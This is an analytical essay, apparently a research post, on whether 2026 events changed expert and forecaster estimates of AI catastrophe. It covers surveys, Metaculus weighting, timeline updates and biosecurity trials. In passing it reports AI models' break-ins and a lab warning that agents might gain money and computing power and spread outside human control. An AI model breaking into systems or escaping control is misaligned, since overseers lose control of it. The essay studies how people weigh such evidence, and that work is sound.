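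The study can't show that any event changed the experts' estimates, because its three rounds took place within a few months and revisions between them would mostly reflect what participants learned from one another. Repeating the study with the same 24 risks and definitions would be a good way to test whether the 2026 break-ins changed expert estimates, since the first study ended before the break-ins became public.

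### The majority for slowing down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced models. No earlier survey with the same wording is known, so it is unclear whether researchers changed their minds after the summer's break-ins and September's warnings, though the timing suggests they did. Before citing the majority as a reaction to those events, one would need to see the questionnaire and find out who took part.

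The closest earlier question is in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. It asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future:

| | 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much or somewhat slower | 35% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38% |

The 35% and the figure of more than half are not directly comparable because they come from different questions. The 2023 question was about hope, and someone can feel more hopeful about slower progress while opposing every practical way to slow it. Researchers also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the objection that a cautious country would fall behind a reckless one. The word "frontier" also matters, because a researcher who works on medical imaging could support slowing a handful of companies without expecting her own work to slow.

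Even if support for slowing down really did rise, that wouldn't necessarily mean researchers had raised their estimates of AI risk. AI progress had become much faster since 2023. A researcher who always wanted progress at the 2023 speed would have chosen "current speed" then and "slower" three years later, without changing her mind about how dangerous AI was.

### People who see unpublished results

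Employees of AI companies often use models and read test results long before outsiders can. If they became alarmed while outside experts did not, the reason might be unpublished evidence.

The clearest case of one event changing an insider's position is Sam Altman's reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the break-in rattled Altman, a leading advocate of rapid development. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said that the world might need to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt. This is better evidence than a general expression of worry, because he named the event himself and pausing training is expensive. But it only concerns his views on pace, and he gave no probability before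 or after the break-in. As chief executive of the company responsible, he also had good reason to sound as if he took it seriously.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described another warning from OpenAI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that AI agents might earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks outside human control. He wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible" without action.

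The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatories, warns that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Employees who signed it gave various reasons. Dawn Song pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities, so a dangerous-capability evaluation was at least part of the case for her. Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months for years, however often she updated her predictions. Someone who keeps being surprised in the same direction has not been updating enough, according to the principle of conservation of expected evidence.

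A signature is still weaker evidence than it might appear. A person can want the ability to slow or stop AI development without wanting to use it yet. The statement also had no earlier version to compare it with, and the number of people who declined to sign is unknown. A signature count could double because organizers sent more emails, even if nobody's views had changed.

Personal probabilities are more precise, but most are reported without the person's earlier estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high." Connecting his figure to an event would require an estimate he gave before it.

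Anonymous accounts are even harder to use. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. If these employees had changed their minds, as "no longer" suggests, that would be more informative than a long-held fear. They may have seen worrying test results, but they could also have been reacting to the summer's break-ins, the July statement and Coxon's resignation, public events that an outsider has already counted.

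Nor can a reader tell how many employees "many" is, or whether they worked on the models in question. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and a reporter needs 20 worried ones for a story. Even if only 3% are worried in normal times, there are 120 to choose from. An outsider might think such a story 95% likely if the unpublished results are alarming and 75% likely if they are routine, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. A confidential poll of the whole staff would be far more informative. If a majority calling the models unsafe were 50% likely in the first case and 10% likely in the second, the ratio would be 5. (These figures are also invented.)

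When sources are anonymous, readers can't check whether two stories rely on the same people, so they can't tell whether the second adds anything. Anonymity doesn't suggest that a source is wrong, because employees may have signed confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs. Readers also couldn't check the redacted evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic, but METR had seen it and put its reputation behind a conclusion.

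## What moved forecasters

Surveys of AI researchers are a year or more apart, but forecasters can change their estimates on the day of an event, and the most prominent ones publish their reasons. Most of what they publish is about timelines, though, and a forecaster who expects powerful AI sooner doesn't necessarily think a catastrophe is more likely.

### How a platform combines its users' forecasts

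Anyone can answer a question on the forecasting site Metaculus and revise the answer later. The site's community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site isn't a prediction market. Users stake no money and receive scores designed to reward honest forecasts.

Metaculus orders users' latest forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the total weight. If 60 people revise their answers after a new model comes out, the community prediction can move within days, even if the other 1,840 do nothing. The number of forecasters therefore overstates how many people determine the current figure, and a few dozen newcomers with unusual views can make it seem that many forecasters have changed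 their minds.

### Metaculus's dates for general AI

Metaculus has one question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive and another about "general" AI. The weaker version requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a form of the Turing test and a 1980s video game. The stronger version also requires the system to assemble a model car.

Metaculus' question about weakly general AI opened in January 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median forecast had since dropped by about 25 years, to January 2026. In the winter of 2024–25, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026, so nearly all of the shortening had happened by then. The ranges below cover the middle half of the forecast.

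| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Oct 2026 (Sept 2025 to May 2029) | |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to June 2041) |
| Between late July and late Oct 2026 | Sept 2027 (Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

Between the winter of 2024–25 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 20 months later. The passage of time is enough to explain the move, without any loss of confidence in AI progress. The earlier forecast put roughly 43% of the probability on dates before mid-June 2026. Someone who learned only that the system had not arrived would have spread that 43% over the remaining dates, moving the median to about the end of 2028. The median in Metaculus's June figures was earlier than that, so the other news of those months had, if anything, brought the date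 forward.

The next change was a real shortening of timelines. Within about five months at most, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost 10 months earlier, and the median for general AI moved 27 months earlier. During that period, OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in. GPT-6 Astra may also have come out then, but the date of the autumn reading is too uncertain to tell. Each question's page has a chart of its daily forecasts, so anyone testing the effect of a particular event can compare the day before with the week after.

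The general AI question had about 1,900 forecasters at both readings, so fewer than 100 people can have joined in between, allowing for rounding. But because of the weighting, 60 newcomers could have moved the median by themselves, so the change doesn't prove that existing forecasters changed their minds.

### Forecasters who explain their changes

Tracking one forecaster avoids the problem that a group's members change over time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In 2022, his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, was 2027. It did not change after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, as one would expect of someone who had foreseen models like them. In 2023 and 2024, most other forecasters who published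 dates more than once moved theirs earlier.

In 2025 most of these forecasters moved their dates later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. By August his AGI median was the end of 2029. He attributed the first delay mainly to his colleagues' argument that AI would still have gaps to close after it had mastered the benchmarks. Progress that year was also steadier than some had expected, as ryan_greenblatt described after GPT-5. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The later estimate can't be attributed to any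 release.

The group then checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The group's 2026 forecasts use three different milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
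- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Time horizons |
| August | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Coding productivity, revenue and time horizons |
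| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo's even chance of arrival before 2029 becomes "likely" in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The gap between April's "mid-2028" and November's "2027" understates how far the forecasts moved, because the November date is for a harder milestone.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) cited METR's new task set and its results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. The update also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling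 every four months, that threefold reduction brings the date forward by a little over six months, so around a third of the change in his forecast came from his impression of one model. Many members of the public reacted to ChatGPT in the same way.

In August the group gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working unaided. He expected that gain to double every five months and an Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

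The date Kokotajlo extrapolated from uplift depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward by eight months. A METR study of developers had found an uplift of no more than 1.2, which would delay the date by almost a year, though METR thought that figure was too low. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date by extrapolating from revenue and from time horizons, but he had chosen the inputs for all three extrapolations.

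METR's report of November 5 had the largest effect. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the report showed that an internal index of Anthropic's model capabilities had been rising by about 15 points a year, but had risen by about 29 a year since October 2025, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Added to the original rate, that is in line with the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed to AI five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

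Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. A result that unexpected should change a forecast substantially if it is correct. But METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, and the 80% was explicitly a guess. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched an acceleration of 1.7, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

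In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of these updates but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were updating months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asked. This is a fair criticism of anyone who had believed the companies, but for people who suspected them of boasting, an outside group's estimate was new evidence.

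The reasons these forecasters give are far more closely tied to AI capability than Grok's outburst was, and they have moved their dates both earlier and later. But a single report prompted many of the November updates, so ten shortened timelines that month may reflect only one piece of evidence.

### What forecasters failed to expect

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to predict both short-term developments and long-term dangers. They submitted their last forecasts at the end of October, a month before ChatGPT came out. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the 172 questions once the outcomes were known. Four results in AI surprised both groups, and superforecasters more than experts:

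| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave | Chance domain experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The four ratios multiply to about 65, but all four results reflect fast progress in language models, so the true combined ratio may not be much larger than the largest single ratio, about 4. Even that ratio directly supports only the experts' view of AI progress, not their view of its dangers.

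Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply extending the current trend, and both groups expected too much from green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide. Superforecasters therefore weren't bad forecasters in general, and their error on AI may have come partly from a habit of expecting slow change that serves them well on other topics.

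Later forecasts of AI were sometimes much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared results with predictions made around the start of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Of the five benchmarks related to AI research, the largest error was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges and the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Forecasters expected 62%, and models reached 82%.

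Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. Experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, also reported his own errors. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He blamed his early errors mainly on placing his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it.

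### Whether surprise changed estimates of risk

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median domain expert gave 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between these answers and accuracy on the short-term questions, so there is little reason so far to trust either group more about long-term danger. The institute scored the 2022 forecasts but did not collect new ones, so we can't tell from its results whether anyone's view of the danger changed.

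A superforecaster could also have been badly wrong about capability and still have little reason to change her answer. For example, suppose she thought there was a 70% chance that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would arrive this century, and a 3% chance that it would cause one if it did. Her estimate would be 2.1%, and becoming certain that such AI would arrive would raise it only to 3%. To go higher, she would also have to think the AI more dangerous, and an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about that.

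*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one eight-week follow-up in April and May 2023, soon after GPT-4's release. It involved 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, so GPT-4 had evidently not persuaded everyone in that group, although the organizers had chosen participants because they disagreed. LEAP's ninth wave used the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity, but it surveyed a different panel, so any difference in the results could reflect the change of panel as well as changes of opinion. Asking the 2022 participants the same questions again would be the best way to test whether their views had changed.

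Metaculus provides better evidence that forecasters' risk probabilities moved after 2022. In a version of its forecasts that gives more weight to users with good track records, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years rose from 3.1% in June 2022 to 6.2% in September 2023. The estimate for nuclear war also rose, from 1.9% to 2.9%, but the one for engineered pathogens fell from 2.2% to 1.5%, so general pessimism doesn't explain the increase for AI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and the open letters were published during this period, which also covers most of the window in which public concern jumped in Pew's polls. Forecasters and the public therefore became more worried at about the same time, and these figures can't show that forecasters were responding to better evidence.

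Later changes are even harder to explain. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, a set of linked questions by the Metaculus user Tamay, forecasters estimate how likely AI is to be the cause if a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity, and how likely an AI catastrophe is to kill 95% or more. Multiplying these two probabilities by the chance that any catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 gives an implied probability that AI kills nearly everyone.

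| About | Any catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, if one happens | An AI catastrophe kills 95% or more | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Oct 2025 | 35% | 27% | 26% | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | 35% (from 2025) | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

The 35% comes from Tamay (2018), *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*. The implied chance fell by two thirds in a year when METR published its first time horizons and a model outscored most expert virologists. Almost all of the fall came from the question about how many people an AI catastrophe would kill. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) shows that the answer to that question had already dropped from 68% to 45% by about December 2024. No event in the two months of that drop obviously explains it.

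The number of forecasters on that question had grown only from 226 to 241. If the 15 newcomers had submitted the most recent forecasts, they would have carried about 40% of the total weight, enough to cause most or all of the drop if their forecasts were low. Another 58 people had joined by about October 2025, when Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) listed the answer as 26%, so the median could have fallen that far without anyone changing their mind.

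Risk forecasts did not clearly change in the summer of 2026 either. The Metaculus forecast for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 2% in about October 2025 and 1% in late July 2026 or later, after OpenAI's disclosure. Metaculus displays both as whole percentages, so the actual change could be tiny. Over part of the same period, the median forecast date for general AI moved by more than two years. Forecasters revise their timelines when they see new measurements of autonomy, but there is no comparable evidence that they revise their estimates of catastrophe.

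### Why long-range risk questions work badly

Forecasters have little to gain from correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to score the prediction. If humanity survives, though, they gain points for having given a low estimate. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* includes a comment that some users joke about giving low numbers for this reason.

The joke probably matters little for questions about 2100, since few users expect to be alive to collect points then. It matters more for the question about extinction five years after AGI, which Metaculus has scheduled to close in 2036. Lack of feedback is a bigger problem for both kinds of question. A forecaster who is wrong about next year's benchmarks finds out and can adjust, as Todd did, but one who is wrong about 2100 won't find out in time to do the same.

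Some of the questions most specific to AI attract few forecasters. By late 2025, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) had drawn about 1,700 forecasters, with a community forecast of 1%, while *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) had drawn 76, with a forecast of 2%. Early in 2025, the same Metaculus question about AI had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. Eight or nine people at 95% and the rest at 1% would produce roughly those figures. A group with a median of 1% could therefore include a sizable minority who think such a collapse will probably happen, and several of them could become far more or far less worried without changing the median.

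Forecasts of the same danger also vary widely with the question asked. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a forecast of 0.3% on the busiest risk question, while the linked questions implied a 12.2% chance of AI killing more than 95% of humanity by 2100, or 3.7% when weighted by track record. Definitions may explain part of the gap between questions, since a 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people alive. But weighting the same questions differently changed the estimate more than threefold, which is more than the doubling between 2022 and 2023.

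Forecasters can also disagree about what would count as a correct answer. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, but someone could expect AGI by then and still give a low probability because Bostrom might use a stricter definition or decline to comment. Questions that begin "five years after AGI" also depend on what counts as AGI. Five years can pass before their 2036 closing date only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus's forecasters gave general AI only about an even chance of arriving by then.

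## How to build measures that respond to dangerous capabilities

In 2026, forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI by more than two years, but barely changed their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They may have had good reasons, or may not have considered what the new models meant for the risk. A surveyor could have told the difference by asking them in advance how much they would change their risk estimates if models became more capable, then asking for their estimates again once those models arrived. This method works for any evaluation or incident that people can describe before it happens.

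### What the second answer should be

The surveyor needs three numbers from each person: the chance that the result occurs, the risk if it does, and the risk if it doesn't. The law of total probability, which Carlsmith applied to GPT-6, turns them into the estimate that the person should hold today:

risk now = p × (risk if the result occurs) + (1 − p) × (risk if it does not)

Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a trial next year will find that AI lets novices grow a virus. She puts the risk of a major epidemic by 2035 at 6% if the trial finds this and 2% if it doesn't. Her estimate today should be 3.2% (0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2%). It should rise by 2.8 percentage points if the trial finds the effect and fall by 1.2 if it doesn't. If she tells the surveyor that her estimate today is 5%, her estimates are inconsistent, and she can correct them before the trial reports its result.

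The formula also helps in choosing which results to ask about. The estimate rises by (1 − p) times the gap between the two conditional forecasts if the result occurs, and falls by p times the gap if it doesn't, so it changes by 2p(1 − p) times the gap on average. With a gap of 4 points, the average change is 2 points when the result is 50% likely and less than 0.4 points when it is 95% likely. A test that everyone expects AI to pass is therefore a poor measure, even if its subject is alarming.

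People can have good reasons to depart from their earlier answers, such as other news or a result that differed from the one they imagined. The second survey should ask whether they had heard about the result and what else had changed their minds. It should also include people who did not take the first survey, because those who did might stick to their earlier answers just to look consistent.

### Experts' forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

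In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 top generalist forecasters, about the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median answers:

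| What experts had to assume | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute gave participants thirteen scenarios about AI's abilities, and several others raised the experts' median by a similar amount. The top forecasters gave similar answers.

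A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies a likelihood ratio of about 5. That is a large response to a written test, even one on which AI matches a team of virologists. In the earlier invented example, an individual-level result on the same test had a ratio of only 1.44, but that was for a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is much smaller, and if one happened, help with laboratory work could be a larger part of the explanation.

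The third row is harder to explain. The median risk was slightly lower if a model enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus than if it did well on a test, though the first sounds far more dangerous. With only 46 experts, the difference may be due to chance. Some experts may also have treated a high score as a sign that the model could do much more than answer questions.

The law of total probability limits how likely someone who gave both median answers could have thought the virology result was. If she gave it more than a 20% chance, that possibility alone would put her overall risk estimate above the 0.3% median. If she gave it a 10% chance, her estimate of the risk without the result would have to be about 0.17%. These limits apply to each person's answers but not necessarily to the group's medians, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median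 answer to another.

Most of the experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to compare o3 with teams of virologists, and found that the model had already reached that level by April 2025. The scenario that experts were asked to assume had placed this result in the first quarter of 2026, about a year later. An expert who stood by her answers should have raised her risk estimate about fivefold.

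She might then have lowered it again because of safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. They included measures to stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biological safeguards in the months after o3's result, but a company can't impose the legal requirement. A follow-up survey would need to ask respondents which of these measures they thought were in place. Otherwise, an expert who had responded to both the danger and the safeguards would look the same as one who had ignored both.

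### Whether later answers moved as promised

The institute appears not to have asked the same people again. Parry, Williams and colleagues ran the nearest test in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts several months after o3's result. The respondents' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the 2025 experts' estimate before the result.

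This suggests that the fivefold increase did not happen, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. The second group included many more generalist forecasters, and its members disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of the outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The question was also slightly broader, since an outbreak could qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage instead of 100,000 deaths, which should have raised the estimates if it had any effect.

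The survey was part of a better test of whether evidence moves risk estimates. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly gave some of them access to language models as well as the internet, and removed the biological safeguards from some of the models. Before the results came in, the forecasters predicted how many novices would complete the three most important tasks.

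| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The trial found no significant difference between the two groups of novices, which was reassuring for almost everyone who had expected AI to help. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. If movement in either direction had been equally likely, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants also saw one another's forecasts, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the trial's reassuring results. Public polls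 have rarely tested whether concern also falls after reassuring results.

Forecasters changed their estimates of what novices could do in a laboratory much more than their estimates of an outbreak. That is reasonable, because an outbreak also requires an accident or someone who wants to cause one, and then a failure to contain it. This also helps explain why the virology result might not have multiplied the risk by five. o3 could explain how to troubleshoot experiments, but models available a few months later did not measurably help novices complete them.

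The forecasters also gave answers that can be checked after a future trial. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. They said their median estimate of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded. Whoever runs the next trial should show the estimate each forecaster said they would give next to the one they actually give, because medians can hide individual changes.

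### Separating faster progress from greater danger

People can become more worried about AI because they expect it to improve faster or because they think a given level of AI is more dangerous. LEAP's ninth wave asked for the risk under different rates of progress, which makes it possible to separate these reasons. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity. These are the experts' medians:

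| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

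Suppose those two scenarios were the only possibilities, and a forecaster gave rapid progress a 25% chance. With the experts' conditional forecasts, her total risk by 2100 would be:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

METR then reports that progress at a leading company has sped up, and she raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%:

0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 2% = 6%

Her total has risen by half, although she thinks neither scenario is more dangerous than before. The 2026 break-ins could have produced the same total for a different reason. If she had kept the chance of rapid progress at 25% but raised the risk within that scenario to 18%, the total would also be 6%. Researchers could not distinguish these changes if they asked only for the total. They should ask for the chance of each scenario and the risk within it, then check which answers change after a new time horizon and which change after a break-in.

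LEAP's published medians show why the surveyor needs each person's own numbers. Without assuming any rate of progress, the experts gave medians of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If slow and rapid progress were the only possible scenarios, those figures would imply a chance of rapid progress of 24%, 25% and 38% respectively. But the scenarios describe AI in 2030, so their chances should be the same whichever deadline the question uses. The mismatch doesn't show that any expert was inconsistent, because progress could fall between slow and rapid, and medians need not obey the law of total probability.

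Under rapid progress, the median expert on the panel put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Asking both questions in every wave would show whether panelists had become more pessimistic in general or about AI in particular.

Forecasts of a smaller disaster could provide feedback much sooner. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. The event would not necessarily raise people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who had expected several such warnings might not react, and someone who thought it would lead to strict controls might lower her estimate. Surveyors should ask people in advance whether they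 expect several such events and whether they think one would lead to strict controls, because the answers may seem obvious afterwards.

### When people agree about a test but not what it means

In a pilot survey around the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much faster AI progress might become if AI did more of the research, and what would follow. Only 18 people took part, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, so that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

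The experts' median chance was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then gave new estimates, assuming that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which closed most of the gap. Assuming a high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, changed neither group's estimate much, because many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027.

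Superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about whether faster progress would be dangerous. METR asked about extreme events such as disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and sudden changes in the world's energy use. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but their estimates did not converge. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and many doubted that even such AI could quickly overcome physical obstacles and human intervention.

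These medians could easily have come out differently, because there were so few participants and they sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the pattern offers one explanation for what happened on Metaculus in 2026. People who see new measurements of AI's research ability may expect powerful AI sooner without learning much about how dangerous it will be. Tests of whether models seek access they shouldn't have, or whether safeguards stop determined users, would provide more direct evidence about the danger.

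The pilot also shows that changes in percentage points can mislead. An expert whose estimate rose from 20% to 40% would add 20 points, while a superforecaster whose estimate rose from 0.4% to 0.8% would add 0.4 points. On a chart, only the expert would appear to have reacted, although both had doubled their estimates. Surveys of small risks should therefore report the ratio between the old and new answers as well as the difference.

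### Forecasts made by AI models

Human panels are slow, and LEAP may ask about a subject only once a year. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. The models make new forecasts every week, and each does its own web research and writes a short explanation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

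AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with no more than one model from each family. The headline forecast is the median of the four. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the launch figures for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, next to those of LEAP's experts:

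| | AI models, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

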